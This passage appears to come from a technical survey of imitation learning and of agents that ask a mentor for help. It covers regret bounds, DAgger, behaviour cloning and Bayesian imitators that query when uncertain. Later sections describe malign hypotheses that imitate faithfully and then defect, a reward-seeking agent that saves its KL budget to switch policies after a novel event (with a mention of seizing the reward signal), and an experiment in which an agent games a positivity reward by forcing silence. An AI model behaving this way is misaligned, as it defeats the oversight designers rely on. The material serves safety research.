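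**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The proof separately bounds the regret from taking worse actions (action-based) and the regret from being in worse states (state-based). Action-based regret is at most one unit of reward per mistake, or 690 in the example.

The proof for the state-based part tracks how far the distribution of the agent's states drifts from the mentor's. We can choose any set of states at each step and define the payoff as the probability that the next state falls in it. If the transition probabilities satisfy local generalization, so do these payoffs. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the limit of 7 percentage points holds for all such choices at once. The two distributions therefore never differ by more than 7 percentage points, so the agent loses at most 0.07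 rewards per step. Total regret is at most about 70,000 out of a possible million.

For n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes then grows as T^(1/(2n+2)), and the chance of catastrophe that each mistake adds shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total added chance is the product of the two, which shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrink at the same rate, apart from constants and logarithms.

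| Dimensions | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed for a factor of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 0.18 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10³³ |

The second reduction allows better settings than these. A query probability of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and a distance of T^(−2/(2n+1)) would improve the factor to 0.01 in one dimension, but only to 0.52 in ten. The difficulty is that queries have to cover the state space. In 2012 Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent as Plaut and colleagues for infinite state spaces by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. A mentor can therefore replace that assumption without worsening the rate, although regret is then measured against the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

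### What the theorem requires in practice

The agent must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this remains a major open problem. Even rare failures matter, because the guarantee depends on every mistake adding very little to the chance of catastrophe. If the agent wrongly treated the state as familiar in 1 percent of its 690 mistakes, about seven of them could each raise that chance by as much as 10 percentage points instead of 0.01. The limit on the total increase would then rise from 7 to about 76 percentage points.

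The agent must also observe the whole state. If its measurements don't reveal a crack in the dam, a water level that was safe last year will look familiar, and the agent won't ask for help.

The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows, which is a realizability assumption about the mentor instead of the environment. Without it, the usual mistake bounds grow as √T, and the last reduction no longer gives sublinear regret. For an infinite class, the algorithm constructs a finite approximation, which can be enormous. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the proof's upper bound on its size is about 10⁷⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries, since their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

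### Weighing hypotheses or measuring distance

The Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the true environment, and their guarantees weaken as the prior gives that environment less weight. But they can handle environments in which the whole history matters. The distance-based agent needs no hypothesis about the environment and has an explicit rate for total regret, including losses from irreversible mistakes. However, it depends on someone finding a representation in which nearby states call for similar actions. It still weighs hypotheses about the mentor and uses distance to decide when to trust them.

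The two approaches can differ on which situations count as new. Suppose a pump is safe to run dry twice but breaks the third time, and the measurements don't record how many times it has run dry. The distance-based agent sees no difference between the second and third occasions. A Bayesian agent can consider the hypothesis that the third occasion is different, because "the third time" has a short description.

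The same sensitivity can produce needless queries. In Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, a moment counts as novel if a short program can single it out, and the step number alone can be enough. Step 1,048,576, for example, has a short description because it is 2²⁰. With a large enough L, the agent hands over at that step even if nothing around it has changed.

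## Imitating a demonstrator and how small errors compound

An agent that only imitates its mentor (called the demonstrator or expert in papers on imitation) doesn't have to learn how the environment responds to its actions, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. A program that imitates the reservoir operator only has to predict which setting she will choose, and each of her choices tests that prediction. Its hypotheses give probabilities for her next action, so the program never avoids an action because a hypothesis predicts disaster. But an imitator gives up most of the chance to outperform its mentor.

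The difficulty is that the imitator is trained on situations the mentor got into, but has to act in situations it gets into itself.

### How one error leads to others

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game by watching a person drive. It predicts the person's steering well, even on images left out of the training data, yet it soon drives off the road. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road, and the screen then shows a view that is rare in the training data. The program is more likely to make another error there, which takes the car further off course.

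In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) bounded the damage from compounding errors, and their bound grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action from the mentor, averaged over the steps of the mentor's own episodes.

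1. The expected number of disagreements in one of the mentor's episodes is Tε, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε.
2. Until the first disagreement, the imitator goes through the same states as the mentor and pays the same costs.
3. After it, the imitator may be in states that the training data don't cover. In the worst case it loses 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total.

The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε · T = T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator has up to a 10 percent chance of going astray and can then lose up to 100, so the bound is 10. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.1. The expected loss can reach 10 only if all the disagreements fall on the first step. If they are equally likely at every step, the same argument gives about 5.

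Such growth also occurs in simple prediction tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The learner sees the correct previous item during training, but only its own previous prediction afterwards. For the same T and ε, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

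### Labels for the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues found that extra laps by a human driver did not reduce how often the imitator fell off the track. The laps were very similar, and few showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because its mentor always jumped well before reaching them.

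Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the mentor's actions and train a first policy to predict them.
2. Let the current policy act, and ask the mentor what they would do in each state it reaches. In some versions the mentor also takes over at random steps.
3. Add these states and answers to the data, and train the next policy on everything collected so far.
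4. Repeat, and keep the policy that performs best in a separate test.

This lets the designer measure ε in the states the imitator itself reaches. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the mentor takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's expected extra cost is then at most uTε. The proof starts with an episode controlled entirely by the mentor and hands steps to the imitator one at a time. Each change adds at most u times the probability of disagreement at that step.

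If the mentor can recover from any mistake with a loss of 5, the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.5. DAgger needs this kind of recoverability. In Kosoy's mirrored environments, a wrong first action loses every later reward, so u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again.

ε may also change, because the guarantee for DAgger uses the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, including awkward states the mentor would never have entered. After roughly T rounds with unlimited episodes in each, at least one of the trained policies has an error, on the states it visits itself, that exceeds this by at most order 1/T. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the proof requires on the order of T² · ln(1/δ) rounds to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For T = 100 and 99 percent confidence, that is about 46,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes a learning method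 whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy, which neural networks don't guarantee.

In Super Tux Kart, 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger were enough to produce a policy that never fell off the track. Ordinary imitation averaged three or four falls per lap with the same number of examples, according to Bagnell. But the game puts the kart back on the track after every fall. DAgger collects its most useful data by letting the learner make mistakes, and the mentor has to know what to do in the resulting states. Cohen and colleagues contrast a driver who gets a new car after each crash with one who has only one car, and note that all earlier formal work on imitation assumed environments that restart.

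### The passive bound for whole episodes

If episodes restart, we can treat each complete episode as a single observation, and the passive bound then carries over to the imitator's behaviour without interactive labels. Each hypothesis is now a candidate for the mentor's policy, and w is the prior weight of the true policy. The environment's part of each probability is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels, as the policy's part did in the on-policy proof. The imitator therefore never needs to know the environment's part.

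Let P be the distribution of the mentor's episodes, and Pᵢ the mixture's distribution for the next episode after i demonstrations. The passive bound for n demonstrated episodes is

E[KL(P, P₀) + KL(P, P₁) + … + KL(P, Pₙ₋₁)] ≤ ln(1/w).

The whole-episode divergence, averaged over the n stages of learning, is therefore at most ln(1/w)/n. This doesn't limit the error of the final mixture, because the errors can occur in any episode.

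To average in the same way, the imitator must pick a number i from 0 to n − 1 at random before each episode, draw one policy from the posterior weights after i demonstrations, and follow that policy to the end. The distribution of its episodes is then the average of P₀ to Pₙ₋₁. Since KL divergence is convex, the divergence of this average from P is at most the average of the n divergences. Drawing a new policy at every step would produce a different distribution of episodes, which this argument doesn't apply to.

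Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. On average over the possible demonstrations, the imitator's episodes therefore differ from the mentor's by at most

√(ln(1/w)/(2n)).

With w = 2⁻²⁰ and n = 10,000, this is about 0.026. Any event, such as a crash, is then at most 2.6 percentage points more likely in an imitator's episode than in a mentor's, regardless of the episode's length.

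This doesn't contradict the T²ε bound, which takes the error per step as given. Here the average divergence over a whole episode is at most 0.0014 nats, so the longer the episode, the less error is allowed per step. An imitator that strays may still lose everything for the rest of the episode, but the bound on divergence limits how often it strays.

The limit is tighter for events that the mentor never causes. If the imitator causes such an event with probability q, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − q), so the expected value of q is at most ln(1/w)/n, or 0.14 percent per episode. If the mentor is deterministic, any departure from its actions is such an event. Over 10,000 further episodes, the limit still allows about 14 of these events, and one could be catastrophic.

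The result also depends on realizability. Suppose the best hypothesis in the class diverges from the mentor by 0.001 nats per step. Over 100 steps this adds 0.1 nats per episode, and the bound on total variation rises from 0.026 to about 0.23. With 1,000 steps per episode, the bound is 0.71. If the environment never restarts, there is only one episode, and the formula gives 2.6, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. That case needs a different design, in which the imitator queries the mentor when its hypotheses disagree.

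### Log loss and a single trained policy

Practical systems usually train one policy instead of keeping a mixture. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the mentor's actions from recorded episodes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the common version that minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to each recorded action. The policy with the lowest total log loss makes the recorded episodes most likely, so training fits whole episodes even though the loss is a sum over steps.

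For a class of N policies that contains a deterministic mentor, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy loses at most

8R · ln(2N/δ)/n

compared with the mentor, where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. With 2²⁰ policies, 10,000 episodes and 99 percent confidence, this is 1.5 percent of R. Here ln N does the work of ln(1/w), and the guarantee holds for the final policy without averaging over stages. If every step can give a reward of 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

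Their proof considers the probability that two policies choose different actions at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever policy is in control, because the two pass through the same states until they first differ. An error measured in the mentor's episodes therefore applies to the imitator's episodes without an extra factor of T.

The result is stronger for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. If the learner must choose separately among a million rules for each of 100 steps, ln N is 100 times as large as when it chooses one rule for all of them. Random mentors are also harder to imitate, and the error then shrinks only as 1/√n. In that case, when every step carries a reward, the number of episodes needed for a given average loss per step doesn't grow with the episode length T, but the number needed for a fixed total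 loss can grow as T².

Foster and colleagues also show that no method, even with interactive labels and full recoverability, can improve on the linear growth for every class of policies. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one example, the mentor's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right second action can make up for any first action. DAgger learns this simple correction after a few episodes, while a learner that has only recordings must imitate the complicated rule.

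In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the loss stayed about the same or fell as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, with total reward rescaled to a fixed range. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with episode length. Longer bracket sequences seem to need a more complex policy, which weakens the bound even if errors don't compound.

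Interaction matters more if the learner's goal is to do what a noisy mentor intends. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) compares the learner with a noiseless version of the mentor. It shows that learning from recordings alone can then require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with T, whereas a learner that asks for labels avoids this. Suppose a mentor picks the intended action 60 percent of the time. The chance that a 100-step recording follows the intended path throughout is less than 1 in 10²², so the recordings may never show what to do near the end of that path.

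### When actions are continuous

Compounding can be much worse for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a robot's steering angle or motor force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems that seem easy to control. The mentor's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody intervenes and when the mentor is in control.

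They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can achieve a small average error e in the mentor's states. But for any learner that returns a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise, the family includes a problem where the learner's error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ · e, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds however the learner uses the recordings, and whether or not it knows the costs.

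The proof uses pairs of systems that a learner can't distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Each system has a mentor that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other system. Both systems would remain stable if the learner did nothing, but then it would not be imitating either mentor. A smooth policy that matches the demonstrations therefore destabilises at least one of the systems, and small errors there grow exponentially. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Imitation is attractive mainly because it doesn't require learning the environment, but here errors compound because the learner doesn't know the dynamics.

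The horizon-free bounds still hold because they measure error differently, by counting how often the imitator takes exactly the mentor's action. A program that steers 12.31 degrees where the mentor steers 12.30 already counts as departing from the mentor's episode. If this happens in every episode, the total variation distance is 1, even if the two cars follow almost the same path. Simchowitz and colleagues show that n examples of a function with limited slope can be enough to predict its values to within about 1/n, while the probability of missing the exact value remains 1.

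For a Bayesian mixture, this is a failure of realizability. There are uncountably many smooth policies, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many. All the others have prior weight w = 0, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can compound exponentially.

The lower bound's construction fails for some policies that robot designers already use. These include policies that commit to several actions at once and those whose randomness depends on the state, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. In simulations of the hard system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent errors from compounding exponentially. But if the system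 itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential compounding in every case.

### Language-model agents

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, are usually trained on log loss and use the same network at every step, so the horizon-free results apply better to them than to robots. But a small model may be unable to represent the policy of the larger model it imitates, and then its errors can grow with the length of the output.

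Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that the states of a student model and its mentor moved further apart during a software task. They let the student begin each task and handed the task to a stronger model at a random turn. They then trained the student on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real software bugs, this gave a relative improvement over ordinary imitation of 14 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 percent for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 40.0 percent of the tasks. They measured 36.4 percent for a comparable model trained on complete expert runs, but its developers had reported 40.2 percent. The method also lacks DAgger's guarantee, because the stronger model controls the later states.

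In a version closer to DAgger, the mentor labels every turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, also let the mentor act at random turns, less often as training went on. Their 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 percentage points more than with the best other training method. Their 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8 percent, a gain of 3.6 points. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the students solved only one and three more tasks, respectively.

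A common estimate treats errors at different steps as independent. Under that assumption, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step completes 1,000 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested execution over many steps by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

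*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs either going well or failing badly, and finds no reliable way to predict which will happen. The worst case behind the T²ε bound is also bimodal. An average of 10 errors per 100-step run can mean that every run contains about 10 errors, or that nine runs in ten are perfect and the tenth errs at every step.

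## A Bayesian imitator that queries when its hypotheses disagree

If the environment never restarts, an imitator has to learn from its mentor during its only run, and it can do harm while it still knows little. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for this case that acts alone only to the extent that all its credible hypotheses about the mentor agree, and otherwise leaves the decision to the mentor.

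The mentor's policy may be random and may depend on the whole history. The environment can be of any kind. The class of hypotheses about the mentor can be countably infinite, but it must contain the true policy with some prior weight w.

### How the imitator chooses an action

The designer sets a number α between 0 and 1, and the imitator repeats these steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The hypotheses that remain form the top set.
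2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. Take the action with that probability.
3. If the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the probability left over, query the mentor, who then chooses the action.
4. After a query, update the weights by Bayes' rule. Otherwise leave them as they are.

The imitator's own actions are not evidence about the mentor. If it updated on them, it would become more confident in whatever it already believed.

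Suppose a program imitates a reservoir operator who either opens a gate or keeps it closed.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Opens the gate | Keeps it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| M2 (true) | 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| M3 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |

With α = 0.05, the top set contains all three hypotheses. The program has a 20 percent chance of opening the gate, a 10 percent chance of keeping it closed, and a 70 percent chance of querying the operator. If she opens the gate, the weights become 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, and M3 drops out of the top set. When the program faces the same decision again, the chances are 70 percent for opening the gate, 10 percent for keeping it closed, and 20 percent for querying.

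The operator opens the gate on 70 percent of those queries, so the total probability that it opens is 84 percent, compared with 70 percent if she always decided herself. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. Querying with probability θ adds θ times the mentor's probability, so the total is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's probability. In this example, the total equals that bound.

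### What the theorems guarantee

Let A be the number of actions, θₜ the query probability at step t, and

S = A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the whole future:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ S.

The query probability therefore tends to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would keep querying forever. In general, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3). The sum involves cubes because the proof starts from a bound on squared prediction errors, and the imitator sees the mentor's choice only with probability θₜ, which adds a third factor of θₜ.

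The second theorem is that the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A hypothesis is always in the top set if its weight is above α, and the true hypothesis's weight rarely falls far below its starting value w. If α is a thousandth of w, the probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the top set is at most 0.1 percent. As long as it stays there, the imitator's action probabilities also converge to the mentor's.

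The third result compares the imitator's history over t steps with the history that would have unfolded if the mentor had made every decision. Given that the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is at most

S^(1/3) · t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Each step adds at most ln(1 + θ) ≤ θ to the divergence, so the divergence grows no faster than the bound on queries. The average per step shrinks as t^(−1/3), but the total can grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a long run as a whole will look like one of the mentor's.

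This divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in the passive bound. A mixture can satisfy the passive bound and still give a small probability to something the mentor never does, but this divergence would be infinite if the imitator did such a thing with any positive probability. An event that the mentor would never cause can therefore happen only if the true hypothesis leaves the top set, so the probability that the event ever happens during the imitator's life is at most α/w.

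### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The last theorem covers events that the mentor might cause. Let p be the probability of such an event within t steps if the mentor always acts. Let x be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Cohen and colleagues give an explicit limit on x, which they derive from the inequality

x ≤ p · exp((t²S/x)^(1/3)).

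x tends to zero as p does. The proof multiplies the factors 1 + θ over all t steps. But a limit on the average number of queries isn't enough, because a rare event may occur mainly in histories with unusually many queries, so x appears on both sides.

Earlier theory of imitation assumed that losses have an upper limit. Suppose that, under the mentor, one event does 100 units of harm with a 1 percent chance, and another does a billion units with a chance of one in a billion. Each contributes one unit to the expected harm. If an imitator raises both chances by one percentage point, the first event then contributes two units and the second about ten million. A bound on total variation distance treats the two increases alike. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep devastating events very rare for good reason, so an imitator should preserve that rarity even if nobody can bound the harm.

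The theorem does this only weakly. For very small p, the limit on x is roughly t²S/(ln(1/p))³, so reducing this limit to an eighth requires squaring p. If an event's harm grows in proportion to 1/p, the theorem doesn't limit the expected harm.

The constants are also enormous. With two actions, a true hypothesis with a prior weight of one half, and α = 0.005, S is about a billion. The theorem then keeps an event's probability below 1 percent over 1,000 steps only if the mentor's probability of causing it is below about 10^(−199,000). In practice, the useful guarantee is the α/w limit for events the mentor never causes.

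### The travel-agency simulation

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented travel agency with three clients. A client sometimes asks for a restaurant, and the agent describes a suitable one by four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature to be present with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 of these probabilities, so the class contains 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses. The agent has 17 possible actions, since it can make any of 16 recommendations or do nothing.

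A client leaves if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right set. Omitting a feature that the client always wants is enough to make the client leave.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client left in any run. Clients make a request on three steps in eight, so it queried on about 4 percent of requests.

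At step 1,000 of one run, the true hypothesis assigned probability 2/9 to one recommendation for the second client. Other hypotheses in the top set assigned it between 1/9 and 4/9, so the imitator made this recommendation on its own with probability 1/9.

For the same case, assuming that all hypotheses start with equal weight, the first theorem limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to

17 · 10⁴² · (24 · 3¹² + 12),

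or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. No query probability exceeds one, so the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, and the theorem adds nothing.

Most of this figure comes from α. The proof first shows that a weighted average of the top n hypotheses converges to the truth, for every n. If a hypothesis contributes only a share α to such an average, its error can be up to about 1/α times the average's error, and its squared error up to about 1/α² times the average's squared error. The proof then adds up the errors over as many as 1/α ranks, which is 10¹⁴ in the simulation, although there are only 531,441 hypotheses. Using that number instead would still leave a limit of about 10⁴².

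The factor 1/w allows for wrong hypotheses being ruled out one at a time. In the simulation, one answer from the mentor counts against many of them. For example, the first time the mentor recommends a restaurant without a Michelin star to a client, the answer refutes every hypothesis under which that client always wants one, a third of the class.

A rough calculation comes much closer to the observed number of queries. A hypothesis leaves the top set when its weight falls below about 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 32 nats of evidence. If a client wants a feature one time in three, each answer gives on average 0.23 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that the client wants it two times in three. Each answer tests all four features, so about 140 answers per client are enough, or about 420 for three clients. Halving α would add only about three queries per client but would multiply the theorem's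 limit by eight.

### Assumptions and settings

The imitator's hypothesis class has to include the mentor's exact policy. This is easier to arrange than including a world that contains the agent, because the imitator can be larger than the mentor it models. Still, Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many settings, since a computational model will never match a person exactly. They consider it plausible that the imitator would rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation in the class rarely does, but they have no proof.

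They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but the designer usually doesn't know w. If α is too high, the true hypothesis may drop out of the top set. If α is very low, the theorems allow far more queries. With two actions, w = 2⁻²⁰ and α = w/1000, S is about 6 × 10³⁴. Halving both w and α multiplies S by 16.

The designer can instead let the mentor act alone at first and use the resulting posterior weight as the new w, as with the pessimistic agent. If each answer rules out half the hypotheses, the true hypothesis's weight roughly doubles each time. Starting from w = 2⁻²⁰, about 20 answers could raise it to near one half, and S would fall to about 10¹². But if each answer rules out only one hypothesis in a million, 20 answers make almost no difference.

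The KL bound and the theorem on unlikely events also require fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the imitator or the mentor chose an action. A client who treats messages from a program differently violates this condition, and so does a mentor who loses practice because the imitator rarely asks.

The mentor must also always be available to answer. Paul Christiano raised this point in the discussion of Michael Cohen's post presenting the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). If many systems relied on such queries, they might all stop and wait for people at the same time.

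### Whether the number of queries must grow with 1/w

The title of Cohen's post refers to the danger that training or Bayesian updating selects a model with goals of its own. If such a malign hypothesis gives a harmful action a high probability at an important moment, the imitator still uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives that action. The disagreement makes a query likely, and the mentor's answer counts against the malign hypothesis.

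Evan Hubinger suggested that this defence could fail if many malign hypotheses predicted the mentor's actions correctly until the true hypothesis dropped out of the top set, and then all changed their predictions together. Cohen replied that this wouldn't work if α is low enough, because hypotheses that make the same predictions as the true hypothesis gain no weight relative to it.

Malign hypotheses can still make the imitator query often. Christiano described a case with N equally weighted hypotheses and N decisions. On every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On one of these decisions, the dissenter is the true hypothesis and all the others recommend a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to query every time. With a million hypotheses, it may need about a million queries, although the passive bound is only 13.8 nats.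 Cohen agreed that the number of queries can grow at least in proportion to 1/w, and noted that his own bound is worse.

He thought the worst case would be rare at first, because early answers would contradict large groups of hypotheses at once. In his view, the linear growth in queries would begin only when the remaining wrong hypotheses could all predict the mentor but deviated at different moments. The number of queries would then depend on the weight of these hypotheses relative to the true one.

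Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm based on a similar idea for two actions and deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. At the start, the imitator discards hypotheses with a weight below δ. After each query, it discards those that the answer contradicts. It acts alone if the hypotheses recommending one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it queries.

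Each query removes about half of the remaining prior weight until that weight nears ε. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so the total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With δ = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, that is about a thousand instead of a million.

Christiano accepted this for mentors who don't act at random, and expected the ratio to be squared for those who do. But he thought it quite possible that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models of people are a trillion bits long, a malign model could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, and an overhead proportional to the ratio would then be prohibitive. Cohen guessed that the intended model would be shorter, since a malign model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

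### When a reward maximiser stays close to an imitator

Developers also use imitators to restrain agents that seek reward. They train a language model, most famously ChatGPT, to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward while penalising or limiting its KL divergence from the original model, called the base policy. They hope that an agent close to an imitation of people will rarely take actions that people rarely take.

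Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian mixture. One reason is that divergence is asymmetric. If the mentor never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it with a probability of 0.5 percent, the mentor's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the mentor.

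Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about the mentor, the class of all computable policies contains a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. The twin's program needs additional instructions to recognise E, calculate the reward and search for a good enough policy. If these take Δ bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two make identical predictions until then.

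After E, the mixture therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. An agent can then switch to that policy with a total KL divergence from the mixture of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 1,000, this bound is 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per step over a million steps. The agent can behave like the imitator until E occurs and save its KL budget for the switch.

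More training data hardly helps, because simple new events never run out. After a billion steps, for example, step 2³⁰ is still to come. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To rule out near-maximal reward, the permitted divergence can therefore increase only extremely slowly. This is a safety problem if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour that the agent is capable of, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

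Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. If the base policy imitated the mentor perfectly and the mentor would never follow the plan with the highest expected reward, a KL limit would exclude that plan, but a total variation limit of one percentage point would let the agent follow it with 1 percent probability.

#### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. An open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

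When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base policy, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came near the beginning, because silence became likely under the base policy once the pattern was established. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. When allowed 10 nats, it could not force the student to stay silent, but it used almost all of them trying, with moderate success.

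A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations with a teacher contains such repeated silence, so the agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from the model of it. When the researchers doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore does not rule out a lasting change in behaviour.

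When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time. There were only three training runs with each budget, excluding a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. The results show that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with a budget of only 10 or 20 nats. They don't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on.

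Such behaviour is unlikely when someone only samples from the imitator, but the agent finds it because it searches for reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation that involves no such search. They reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including Christiano's about malign hypotheses.

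#### Using the cautious imitator as the base policy

The 2022 algorithm offers a fix, which is to use the lowest probabilities in the top set as the base policy, without rescaling them to add up to one. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, none of these probabilities exceeds the mentor's, so an agent's divergence from this base policy is at least as large as its divergence from the mentor. Any policy that keeps its divergence from the base policy within the budget therefore also keeps its divergence from the mentor within the budget, and never takes an action the mentor would never take.

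The agent may then be unable to act within its budget. In the first step of the reservoir example, the lowest probabilities were 20 and 10 percent, which sum to 30 percent. Any policy that always acts has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, at such a step, so a budget of 10 nats would cover only eight such steps. The agent must therefore be able to query the mentor instead of acting.

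The budget must also be small. Even when it is measured from the mentor's policy, a budget of 10 nats lets an agent raise the probability of an event from one in a billion to about 50 percent. Only events with zero probability under that policy stay excluded whatever the budget.

### Approximating the top set with several models

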